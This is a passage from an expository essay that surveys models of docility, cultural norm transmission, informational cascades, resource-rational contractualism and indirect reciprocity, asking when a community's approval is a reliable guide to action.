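However, people tend to approve of what suits them. The paper acknowledges that a learner can rely on approval only if its interests overlap with those of the people reacting. A farmer has no reason to teach his own child bad technique, but the farmer's rival might. The paper draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of early human groups to argue that their members' interests overlapped enough for approval to be reliable. After a collective hunt, for example, all the hunters were present when the group shared out the meat, so they could see who took too much.

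In the donation game, this bias favours cooperation. The partner approves when the agent cooperates, because the partner gains 3 and the loss of 1 falls on the agent. But the partner would also approve of an act that took 3 from the agent and gave the partner 1, leaving the two worse off by 2 in total. The approval of those who benefit encourages giving in general, including when the giver loses more than the recipient gains.

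### Simon's tax on docility

People who follow approval will often give things up for others. Simon (1990), in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, used a short evolutionary model to explain why they need not be outcompeted by people who ignore approval. He measured success in offspring and defined altruism as behaviour that gives others more offspring and the altruist fewer. His b and c also count offspring and are unrelated to the payoffs in the donation game.

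Simon began with a population in which a proportion p are altruists and the rest are selfish. Without altruism, everyone would have X offspring. Each altruist has c fewer, and adds b offspring to the population, shared out at random. The average numbers of offspring are:

F_A = X − c + bp for altruists,

F_S = X + bp for selfish individuals.

Both kinds receive the same help, so altruists are always c behind and gradually disappear.

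Simon then added docility. Docile people acquire skills and knowledge from their society, such as avoiding hot stoves without ever having touched one. They also acquire what he called "proper behaviors", which win them support from others. Together these give a docile person d more offspring. But docile people accept most of what they learn without checking it, so their society can also teach them to be altruistic. The averages become:

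F_A = X + d − c + b(c)p for docile altruists,

F_S = X + b(c)p for selfish individuals.

Here b(c) means that the benefit to others depends on how much the society demands. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves d − c, so docile altruists become more common as long as they gain more from docility than they lose through altruism. Simon compared this loss to a tax on the benefits of docility.

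Suppose that X is 2, d is 0.5, c is 0.2 and b(c) is 0.6, and that half the population is docile. Docile altruists then average 2.6 offspring and selfish individuals 2.3. If the society raised its demands until c was 0.6, docile altruists would average fewer offspring than selfish individuals, however much their sacrifices helped others.

The benefit to others cancels out of the comparison between altruists and selfish people, so altruists can prosper in this model even if nobody repays them and their help goes equally to the selfish. But docile people would just as readily accept a demand that helped nobody or did harm. Simon relied on competition between societies to remove such demands, because a society that teaches helpful behaviour will grow faster than one that does not.

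He also worked out how much a society should demand if each further sacrifice does less good than the last. To make docile people multiply as fast as possible, it should raise its demands until p × db/dc = 1. For example, if b(c) is the square root of c, the best demand is p²/4, which is 0.01 offspring when a fifth of the population is docile and 0.25 when everyone is. A society can ask more of its altruists as they become more common, because each of them then receives more help from the others.

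Docile people would do even better if they took the useful advice and ignored the altruistic demands. Simon argued that they cannot tell the two apart well enough, and that checking every piece of advice would remove much of the benefit of being docile. By Heiner's condition, if nine rules in ten benefit the follower by 1 and the tenth harms the follower by 1, rejecting rules that look altruistic helps only someone who is more than nine times as likely to reject a harmful rule as a useful one. Simon accepted that the mechanism would weaken if people could tell useful advice from altruistic demands perfectly, or pretend to behave properly without anyone noticing.

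In his account, people do not choose to be docile, at least to the extent that docility is genetic, so the model explains how selection could produce agents that heed approval. An agent that chose its rules deliberately would have the same reason to be docile only while it could not tell the rules that benefit it from those that harm it.

### Altruistic norms that spread alongside useful ones

Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, turned Simon's idea into a model in which genes and culture evolve together. Some people carry a gene variant that lets them internalise norms, which means they come to value a norm for its own sake and feel guilt or shame when they break it. The variant lowers their fitness by a fraction u. Carriers can acquire a personally useful norm, such as good hygiene, which multiplies fitness by 1 + t, and an altruistic norm, which multiplies it by 1 −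 s. A carrier with both norms has fitness (1 − u)(1 − s)(1 + t).

Children mostly learn norms from their parents. But when a norm is universal, schools, rituals and social pressure also win over a fraction γ of the carriers who did not learn it at home. Suppose that everyone follows both norms and a few people drop the altruistic one. Their fitness rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), but society wins back a fraction γ of their children. In each generation, their numbers are therefore multiplied by:

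(1 − γ)/(1 − s).

This is below 1 whenever s is smaller than γ. If the altruistic norm reduces fitness by 5% and society converts 30% of those who lack it, the group that dropped the norm shrinks by about a quarter per generation. The altruistic norm "hitchhikes" on the useful one, in Gintis's phrase, because people use the same capacity to acquire both.

People also copy those who are doing well. When Gintis added this tendency, with strength α, the altruistic norm remained stable only if α was below (γ − s)/(1 − γ). In the example, this limit is about 0.36, but it falls to 0.14 if the norm reduces fitness by 20%. Altruistic norms that reduce fitness only a little can therefore survive a good deal of copying, but norms that reduce it a lot are likely to erode as people see that those who ignore them prosper.

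Neither condition depends on what the norm does to other people, so a harmful norm can hitchhike just as well. To find out why most norms are nevertheless helpful, Gintis simulated 256 groups that started with 100 members each. Each group had its own norm, and the norms ranged from very harmful to very helpful for the group. Groups with helpful norms grew faster, and people moved between groups. At the start, 10% of people followed a norm that left them personally worse off, whether it helped or harmed their group. By the end, no harmful norm survived, and more than 85% of people followed a norm that left them personally worse off but helped their group.

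In the simulations, a norm that everyone followed could roughly double a group's fitness or eliminate it, while following the norm initially reduced a member's own fitness by no more than 10%. If norms differed less in their effects, competition between groups would favor the better ones less strongly, and a single isolated community has no such competition.

Internalising a norm also changes what a person wants. Gintis's agents eventually cooperate because they value cooperating, so his model does not show that an agent with fixed, selfish goals would keep following the norm.

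### Whether the community knows better

Docility is useful in Simon's model because society's advice is mostly good. Knudsen (2002), in *Simon's Selection Theory*, identified the assumption that social organisations know better than individuals as critical to the model, and suggested how to justify it within the model's own terms. The assumption needs justifying because everything a society knows comes from its members, past or present. A society can know better than each of them only if it combines what they have found out, or keeps the practices that worked and drops the others.

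Combining judgments can work very well. If 101 people judge a question independently, and each is right two times in three, the majority will be right more than 999 times in a thousand. But this requires people to form their own judgments, and they have less reason to do so when they can copy others.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed the consequence in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, derived his result from a model with many possible behaviours, only one of which suits local conditions. Individuals can find it themselves, losing some fitness in the process, or copy a random member of the previous generation without that loss.

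Suppose that the best behaviour raises fitness from 1 to 1.5, and that learning it individually reduces fitness by a fifth. Individual learners then have a fitness of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Copiers have a fitness of 1 + 0.5q, where q is the share of the people they might copy who have the best behaviour. When nearly everyone learns individually, q is high and copiers are fitter. As copiers spread, fewer people check what works locally and q falls. It settles at 0.4, where copiers also have a fitness of 1.2. The population is then no better off than if nobody had copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

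An agent that follows approval is relying on a group, so it resembles someone who copies the majority more than someone who copies one person at random. In one version of the model, agents look at three people and do what most of them do. If a share q of people have the best behaviour, these agents acquire it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is 78% when q is 70% but only 35% when q is 40%. Following the majority therefore improves on random copying only when more than half of the people already have the best behaviour.

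As a result, a population can miss out on a better arrangement. In the example, individual learners and random copiers settle at q = 0.4. Someone who copies the majority does worse there than either, so majority copying cannot spread. Yet if most people already copied the majority, they could do much better. If one in ten of the people available to copy has come from somewhere with different conditions, the same equations give a stable population in which about 83% of those available to copy have the best behaviour. Majority copiers acquire it about 93% of the time, for an average fitness of 1.46.

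McElreath and colleagues also found that copying the majority can completely replace individual learning when conditions differ only between places, provided that few people migrate and learning for oneself is hard enough. This can never happen when conditions change over time, because just after a change everything people have learned is wrong, and following the majority preserves the mistake. In a changing world, agents that sometimes learned for themselves and sometimes copied one person at random did better than agents that always did one or the other.

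Uncertainty is therefore not always a reason to rely on others. An agent with many options and few chances to try them can gain a lot from people who have tried more, as when a newcomer to an old town asks the residents which wells are safe. But if the agent is uncertain because the world keeps changing, other people's experience may be as out of date as its own. Keynes's investors could not ask anybody who knew what copper would cost in twenty years. When a whole community shares the same radical uncertainty, an agent can still learn from its approval what people want and how they will react to an act, but little about what the act will lead to.

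### Rules as stored agreements

A community's rules may also contain knowledge about what works for people jointly. Contractualism is the view that people should act as they would agree to act under fair conditions. But negotiating every decision would take too long. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues) proposed that people instead use shortcuts that approximate such agreements. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommended that AI systems do the same. It treats rules as the stored results of earlier bargains, which take little effort to apply but are less accurate than working out a new agreement for the case at hand.

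In their formulation, an agent chooses the method m that maximises the expected value of:

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N) − C(m).

Each Δu is how much one of the N affected people gains compared with not cooperating, and C(m) is the cost of using the method. Because the gains are multiplied together, an arrangement that leaves anyone with no gain scores nothing, however much the others get.

Suppose a rule gives each of two neighbours a gain of 2 and takes 0.1 units of effort to apply. A tailored agreement gives them gains of 3 and 2 but takes 3 units of effort to work out. If each option's score is the product of the two gains minus the effort, the rule scores 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 and the agreement 6 − 3 = 3, so they should follow the rule. If all the gains double, the rule scores 15.9 and the agreement 21, so negotiation becomes worthwhile.

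People seem to think harder when more is at stake. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that more people switched from a general rule to a more effortful way of reasoning as the stakes rose. The evidence that the language models they tested did the same was mixed. However, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the psychological theory, argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which way of reasoning people use.

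Levine and colleagues tested the trade-off on four language models with 240 cases. Half were easy cases, in which the usual rule and an imagined negotiation gave the same answer. The other half were hard cases, in which everyone involved would benefit if someone broke the rule. One type of case was about whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, could not be reached. When told to apply rules, the models wrote short answers and did almost perfectly on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they did almost perfectly on both but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was came between the two.

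The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, based on what the people affected would agree to. This favours simulated negotiation, so its high score is not surprising. The experiment shows that rules can save effort but fail in unusual cases, not that the rules of actual communities came from fair bargains. For example, landlords might agree among themselves on a rule about tenants that benefits every landlord, without counting the tenants' losses. An agent that asked only landlords would find that they all approved.

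Approval can also be a better guide than the rule itself. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party that all the neighbours have agreed to. The rule forbids the party, but the people it protects are happy for it to go ahead. An agent that paid attention to their reactions would make the right exception.

### When approval only echoes itself

Even a community of well-informed, rational people can approve of the wrong thing. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). An informational cascade begins when people have good reason to follow those who decided before them, regardless of their own evidence.

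Suppose the members of a community decide one after another whether to approve of a new practice, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right two times in three. Each can see earlier members' decisions but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

The first person follows their own signal. So does the second, because a signal that conflicts with the first person's decision leaves the evidence balanced. If the first two people agree, the third knows of two signals on one side and has at most one on the other, so the third makes the same decision regardless of their own signal. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third decision, and everyone afterwards has the same reason to agree. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

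The first two people are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Otherwise the next two people face the same situation. The chance that the community settles on the wrong choice is therefore:

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

One in five communities ends up approving of a bad practice or rejecting a good one. With weaker signals that are right only 60% of the time, nearly one in three communities does.

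A member who follows the community is right 80% of the time, and one who relies on a private signal is right 67% of the time, so each member is correct to follow. But on average, only 3.6 people reveal their signals before everyone starts to agree. Even if a million people now share the community's choice, it is about as reliable as a majority vote among five people who judged independently.

A cascade may not last, because it rests on so little evidence. When two people have agreed, there is an 80% chance that they are right, so someone whose own signal is right more often than that would go against them if it disagreed. Others who knew how accurate that signal was might follow. This fits Keynes's expectation that conventions with a weak basis would collapse suddenly.

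Approval carries independent information when people have seen the results of an act for themselves, or made up their minds before they heard from others. Otherwise their errors can be correlated, which quickly reduces the information. By a standard statistical formula, n judgments whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred approving neighbours are equivalent to about nine independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5.

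An agent cannot observe this correlation directly, but it can look for signs of it. Agreement between people who have had little contact with each other is better evidence than agreement within a circle of friends. It also helps if people can describe what happened when somebody broke the rule. When nobody breaks a rule, the community gets no new evidence about whether it is still useful.

A community would learn more if some members judged for themselves and said what they concluded. But in the example, anyone who did this would be right 67% of the time instead of 80%, and the people who decided later would benefit. As in Rogers' model, everyone would prefer that somebody else judge independently. People who expect others to disapprove of dissent have another reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and a community can then continue to uphold a norm that most of its members privately reject.

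## How reputation makes cooperation pay

An agent's neighbours may know no more about the world than the agent does, but their approval is still worth having if they treat people they approve of better. Someone who helps a stranger may get nothing back from that stranger, but a third person who hears about it may help the helper. Biologists and game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, in which A helps B because of how B treated others. It can reward cooperation between people who will never meet again.

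### From an act to its consequences

Most models of indirect reciprocity use a one-sided donation game. In each round, only one player, the donor, can help the other, the recipient. An observer uses an assessment rule to give the donor a good or bad reputation based on this choice, and passes it on. Later partners use the reputation to decide whether to help the donor. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) calls the rule for this decision an action rule, and the two rules together a social norm.

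Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, worked out how well informed the later partners have to be. Suppose that people help everyone except those they know to have refused help on their last turn as donor. Suppose also that an agent needs help about once between one turn as donor and the next. If it helps, it loses c. If it refuses, it keeps c but has a bad reputation until its next turn. The person it then needs help from knows this with probability q and refuses, which loses the agent qb on average. Helping is therefore better if:

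qb > c, or q > c/b.

In the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is worthwhile only if partners know the agent's reputation more than one third of the time. When the same two partners meet repeatedly, the chance of another round must exceed one third instead. Reputation can make cooperation worthwhile even if the agent never meets the same partner twice.

The agent also needs enough of a future. If another round follows with probability w, and the agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient in it, the agent can expect to be a recipient w/(2 − w) times before its next turn as donor. The condition becomes:

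qb × w/(2 − w) > c.

q must exceed 0.41 if agents play ten rounds on average, and 0.5 if they play five. If they play only two, helping isn't the better choice even when partners are perfectly informed.

Partners must also act on what they know. If only a share x of the population acts on reputations, qx replaces q. When partners know half of all reputations and the game is long, more than two thirds of the population must act on them. A newcomer can rarely observe q or x directly, so it may not know whether a good reputation is worth having.

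Reputation is less effective at sustaining cooperation in large groups, where a smaller share of people see each act. In one set of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten people saw each act, and the benefit to the recipient was ten times the cost to the helper. Cooperative strategies averaged 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

The threshold for q comes from models in which a reputation is either good or bad. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets reputations and the amount of help vary by degrees. In that model, a low q mainly affects how the population approaches its long-run state. Cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio when reputations respond only weakly to conduct or when help responds only weakly to reputation.

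### Why image scoring is fragile

The simplest assessment rule is image scoring, which counts helping as good and refusing as bad. In Nowak and Sigmund's main simulations, a player's score rose by one with each act of help and fell by one with each refusal. Each player had a threshold and helped recipients whose score reached it. In one run with 100 players and about 2.5 interactions per player per generation, the strategy of helping everyone with a score of zero or more had displaced all others after 166 generations. But when offspring occasionally switched to a random strategy, cooperation kept collapsing and recovering.

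Image scoring is fragile because refusing to help a defector damages the refuser's own reputation. In the running example, a donor who turns away a known defector saves 1 but loses 3q later. If q is above one third, the donor does better by helping the defector too. So whenever a good reputation is worth keeping, donors have no reason to withhold help from people with a bad one. Unconditional cooperators can then spread, and once too few people turn defectors away, defection becomes the most profitable strategy.

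Nowak and Sigmund also simulated donors who looked only at their own score and ignored the recipient's. Fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative, compared with 55% to 80% when donors considered both scores. This is a serious problem for the rule "do what the community approves of", at least if everyone follows it only to protect their own reputation. A good reputation brings rewards only if others treat people with good and bad reputations differently, and under image scoring those who do so are worse off for it.

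Image scoring can survive if a player's social network changes over time. Brandt and Sigmund showed in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard* (2005) that a stable mixture of discriminating and unconditional cooperators can then keep defectors out. Players in such models know more people as they grow older, and so learn more about their partners' pasts, as Nowak and Sigmund explain in their review *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (2005).

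### Excusing a justified refusal

A better rule excuses people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. Four common assessment rules differ only in how they treat donors who meet such a recipient:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
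| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Under simple standing, a donor who refuses to help a defector saves 1 and keeps a good reputation. Stern judging gives the donor another reason to refuse, because helping the defector would lead to a bad reputation. Under shunning, a donor who meets a recipient with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whether or not they help.

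In *How Should We Define Goodness?* (2004) and *The Leading Eight* (2006), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all the rules that work. They let the donor's own reputation count as well, which gives eight possible cases and 256 assessment rules. Combined with 16 action rules, these make 4,096 strategies. Only eight could both maintain cooperation and resist invasion by every other strategy.

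The assessment rules of these "leading eight" agree on five of the eight cases. Anyone who helps a good recipient becomes good, and anyone who refuses one becomes bad, whatever their previous reputation. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ only in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who helps or refuses a bad recipient. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, but image scoring is not, because it treats every refusal as bad.

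Under the agreed cases, a community can punish defectors and recover from mistakes. Someone who accidentally fails to help a good recipient loses help for a while, but can regain a good reputation by helping the next good person. Those who withheld help in the meantime lose nothing by it.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase have since derived the conditions for every evolutionarily stable norm when people make mistakes in acting or judging (*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, 2025). Their results include the leading eight as a special case, but apply only where everyone shares the same view of each person's reputation. They also found norms that give any deviating strategy the same payoff. Under such a norm, a self-interested newcomer would have no reason to prefer the cooperative strategy or to look for a better one.

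### How complex a rule has to be

Approval can guide people with little effort only if the community's assessment rule is easy to apply. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, measured a rule's complexity by the number of terms in its shortest logical statement. Image scoring has one term, because it judges a donor good if the donor helped. Simple standing has two, because it also judges a donor good if the recipient was bad. Stern judging has four, because it judges a donor good if the recipient was good and the donor helped, or if the recipient was bad and the donor refused. The scale went up to 32 and included rules that also considered the donor's reputation and the recipient's previous reputation.

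Santos and colleagues simulated populations of 50 agents under all 65,536 possible rules of this kind, with b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 1%. Under stern judging, donors helped more than 90% of the time, and more complex rules did no better. Simple standing, which had done well when agents could use only simpler strategies, supported less cooperation here. When complicated strategies reduced an agent's payoff, the rules that considered past reputations stopped promoting cooperation, but stern judging still worked.

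The assessment rule can therefore be simple, but applying it may still take a lot of work, because somebody has to find out who helped whom and keep everyone's reputation up to date. In the simulations, a bystander assigned each new reputation and the whole population learned it at once. An agent with access to such a record needs to look up only one word about its partner, but the measure of complexity doesn't count the work of maintaining the record.

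Only about 2% of the possible rules that considered both players' current reputations kept cooperation above 90%, and only 0.2% of the larger set did. Santos and colleagues fixed the rule in each simulation and let only the agents' strategies evolve. Their results suggest that agents who adapt to a community's judgments will cooperate under a suitable rule, but do not explain why a community would have such a rule.

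Santos and colleagues suggest that stern judging may come naturally to people. They cite experiments in which infants preferred puppets that helped others, and also puppets that harmed those who had hindered others. The evidence that infants prefer helpers has since weakened. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), by Kelsey Lucca, Francis Yuen and colleagues, reports a replication in 37 laboratories in which about 49% of infants chose the helper, no more than expected by chance.

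### When people disagree about who is good

In all of these results, everyone agrees about reputations, apart from occasional slips. If people keep their own opinions instead, one mistake can lead to many disagreements. Suppose Ann wrongly thinks Ben is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. Carl then helps Ben. Under stern judging, Ann now considers Carl bad for helping someone she thinks is bad, while the others consider him good. She will also disapprove of anyone who helps Carl.

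Even rare mistakes can eventually destroy agreement in this way. Suppose everyone sees every act, but each observer independently reaches the wrong verdict with probability e. If a majority m of the population shares an opinion of the recipient, the majority that shares an opinion of the donor will be:

m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e.

Each time one judgment builds on another, the majority's lead over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, a unanimous opinion falls to a majority of 99% after one step, 75% after 35 steps and 57% after 100. Eventually, about half of the population considers any given person good, whatever that person has done, so cooperating no longer improves anyone's reputation.

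*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulates all of the leading eight norms with private opinions. Most became unstable once observers could misperceive an act. Even when one of the eight evolved, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) also finds that private judgment makes cooperation less stable and that fewer norms can sustain it.

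Simple standing limits the damage from such mistakes because it always counts helping as good. Ann would approve of Carl for helping Ben even though she thinks Ben is bad, so her mistake about Ben would not affect her view of Carl. Yuma Fujimoto and Hisashi Ohtsuki proved in *Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation in Indirect Reciprocity Under Noisy and Private Assessment* (2023) that simple standing can be evolutionarily stable under private judgment, but stern judging cannot. Stern judging, which did best in Santos and colleagues' simulations, therefore depends on a shared record, and a community without one would do better with a more lenient rule.

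People may also agree about reputations within their own group but not with other groups. *Evolution of Norms for Judging Social Behavior* (Taylor Kessinger, Corina Tarnita and Joshua Plotkin, 2023) found that dividing information between groups tends to destabilise cooperation, unless people interact mainly with members of their own group.

A simplified case helps explain why. Suppose that K groups of equal size all use stern judging, people meet at random, and rare errors have had a long time to build up. Each group considers nearly all of its own members good, but only half of the outsiders, because outsiders act on opinions that the group does not share. Someone who follows the rule then receives help with probability (K + 1)/2K, and gives help equally often. A constant defector receives help with probability (K − 1)/2K and gives none. Following the rule earns more only if:

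b/c > (K + 1)/2.

In the running example, rule-followers earn more than defectors with up to four groups, the same with five, and less with six or more. An insular group can avoid this problem, but its members cooperate mostly with each other, so an outsider may gain little from earning its approval.

When Kessinger and colleagues let people move between groups with different assessment rules, a group that used stern judging could take over the whole population even if it began as a minority. A community could acquire a cooperative rule this way, but only if people can compare groups and switch.

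### Ways to restore agreement

Occasional forgiveness often fails to remedy disagreement about reputations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares two kinds of forgiveness. When observers sometimes gave a good reputation to people who deserved a bad one, they increased the disagreement and made it easier for defectors to invade. When donors sometimes helped people they considered bad, cooperation improved in a few cases but never became complete.

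Finer judgments work better when people can misperceive each other's acts. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), people give each other numerical scores and help anyone whose score is above a threshold. A single misperceived act then changes the score slightly, but often doesn't change whether they help. *The Evolution of Private Reputations in Information-Abundant Landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar remedy, in which observers look at several of a person's acts before judging and overlook an isolated bad one. This can bring people's opinions into agreement even if they never discuss them.

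People can also reach agreement by talking. In *A Mechanistic Model of Gossip, Reputations, and Cooperation* (2024), Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin calculated the minimum amount of gossip needed to create enough agreement to stabilise cooperation. All of these remedies require more observation, memory or conversation than the basic models do. Following approval may therefore require more work from the community than its simple rules suggest.

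A community can also be too lenient. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* applies the leading eight norms to groups whose members can contribute to a shared pot. Relaxed standards made reputations more stable but did not produce cooperation when contributing brought little return. Under moderate standards, all eight norms sustained substantial cooperation.

### Silence, false reports and new names

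A reputation can spread only if somebody reports what happened, which takes time and effort. Everyone benefits from the reports, so each person would prefer to leave the reporting to others. People who benefit from enforcement without contributing to it are called second-order free-riders, and they cause the same problem when enforcement takes the form of punishment.

*Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos) simulated a population in which recipients who reported what the donor had done received a lower payoff. Only stern judging and simple standing sustained much cooperation. Under image scoring and shunning, the cooperation rate stayed below 20%.

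Even the two successful rules worked only if donors could predict who would report. Donors then learned to help people who had a good reputation and were likely to report, so anyone who kept silent lost help. Under stern judging, some cooperation survived even when reporting reduced a player's payoff by a fifth as much as helping did and donors misjudged about one recipient in ten. An online marketplace can make this prediction easier by showing how often each user leaves reviews. But people who have no way to report may get no help.

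False reports weaken the link between conduct and reputation. Suppose that a fraction e of reports claims the opposite of what happened. A donor who helps gets a bad report with probability e, and a donor who refuses gets one with probability 1 − e. Helping therefore improves the chance of a good report by 1 − 2e, and the condition for cooperation becomes:

q(1 − 2e) > c/b.

If partners know half of all reputations, cooperation in the running example survives only if no more than one report in six is false. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's. Players tended to ignore what others told them once it became unreliable. They could then judge partners only by their own experience, which doesn't protect them against a defector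 they have never met.

Honest mistakes in reporting also lower the reputations of people who follow the rules. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) analyses a basic scheme in which a member reported for breaking the rule drops to the lowest reputation, then moves up one level for each period of good behaviour. Suppose that everyone follows the rule, nobody leaves, and 5% of reports are wrong. If recovery takes three periods, about 14% of members are below the top level at any time. If it takes ten, the share is 40%. A longer punishment may deter more people from defecting, but it also does more harm to members who follow the rules.

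Members of online communities can sometimes escape a bad reputation by rejoining under a new name, which Zhang and colleagues call whitewashing. If the community helps newcomers, a defector can keep changing names and collect 3 whenever it needs help, without helping anyone. The community can prevent this by treating newcomers no better than known defectors until they have helped someone. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new names are free. An honest agent may therefore have to cooperate for a while before its reputation brings any benefit.

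Buyers seem to pay more to sellers they have reason to trust. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick and colleagues had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when they could see his record.

### What people do when others can see them

In laboratory experiments on indirect reciprocity, anonymous participants usually play the one-sided donation game repeatedly for money. They see part of each recipient's record and know that nobody they help will be able to help them back. According to Nowak and Sigmund's review, many participants gave more than twice as often when they knew that others would learn what they had done. People with a better record received more. But some participants gave even when nobody would find out, so concern for reputation cannot explain all of the generosity.

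It is less clear that generous people earned more. In one series of experiments, those who gave more also received more, but ended up with slightly less money. In another, the most generous often earned the most, but only after about a dozen rounds. Participants in the second experiment could also see a recipient's whole history of giving. The difference in results is consistent with the models, in which a good reputation is worth more when people are well informed and will interact for a long time.

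Participants also behaved as if they expected others to use image scoring. Those who had refused to help a defector became more likely to help in the next round, apparently to repair their reputation. Participants made much the same choices when they had access to full histories as when they could see only the recipient's score. People may therefore find it hard to excuse justified refusals in practice, even though the rules that excuse them, stern judging and simple standing, are easy to state.

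Reputation can also support cooperation in larger groups. In *Reputation Helps Solve the 'Tragedy of the Commons'* (2002), Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck had groups of six students play two games. In the first, students could contribute to a common pot, as in the experiments on time pressure. In the second, they could help individual members, knowing what those members had contributed. Contributions to the pot usually decline over repeated rounds, but they stayed high in groups that alternated between the two games. Students in these groups gave less help to those who had contributed little, and contributions fell once students knew no more helping rounds would follow.

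Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the same effect occurs outside the laboratory in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2013). They worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted residents to let it reduce their air conditioning when demand was high, to help prevent blackouts. The company posted sign-up sheets near the mailboxes of 2,413 residents. Some sheets asked for names and flat numbers, while others asked only for a code that neighbours could not identify. About 9% of residents signed up when neighbours could see who had joined, and about 3% when they could not. The increase was more than four times what the company had achieved by offering $25.

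The effect was larger in blocks of flats, where neighbours were more likely to see the sheet, and among owners, who could expect to live near the same people for longer. Both patterns fit the conditions on q and w. More than 90% of residents did not sign up, even where everyone could see who had.

Being observed makes people modestly more generous on average. *Does Observability Affect Prosociality?* (2018), by Alex Bradley, Claire Lawrence and Eamonn Ferguson, combined 134 effects from 117 papers. The correlation between being observed and behaving generously was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.18, so observation explained about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The effect was stronger when decisions had real consequences, when people made several decisions, and when somebody was actually watching. In *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (2017), Stefanie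 Northover, William Pedersen and colleagues examined experiments that used only pictures of eyes or similar cues. They found that these cues did not make people more likely to give or increase the amount they gave.

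## How disapproval keeps norms in place, good and bad

A good reputation is worth having when other people reward it, and they can reward almost any conduct. In models of indirect reciprocity, players reward helping because they can do little else for one another. Real communities also approve and disapprove of clothing, food, marriages and revenge.

Suppose that following a norm lowers a person's payoff by 1, and that each of ten neighbours imposes a penalty of 0.2 on anyone who breaks it, perhaps by refusing small favours. Someone who breaks the norm alone saves 1 and loses 2, so a self-interested person follows it, and would do so even if only six neighbours imposed the penalty. This is true whatever the norm does for other people. If each person's compliance gives every neighbour 0.3, all eleven people end up with 2 each, the same as under mutual cooperation in the donation game. If compliance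 gives the neighbours nothing, they end up with −1 each, and if it harms every neighbour by 0.1, they end up with −2 each.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled "moralistic" strategies, which follow a norm, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. They showed that such a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if the punishment is severe enough. It can stabilise any behaviour that leaves the individual worse off, whether or not the group benefits. A visitor who finds everyone following a norm can therefore infer that people lose by breaking it, but not that the norm does any good.

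### What patient players can sustain

The folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. Players who care enough about the future can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others can impose.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved what is now the standard version. Player i's minimax payoff, mᵢ, is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold i when i responds as well as possible:

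mᵢ = min (over the others' actions) of max (over i's own actions) of uᵢ.

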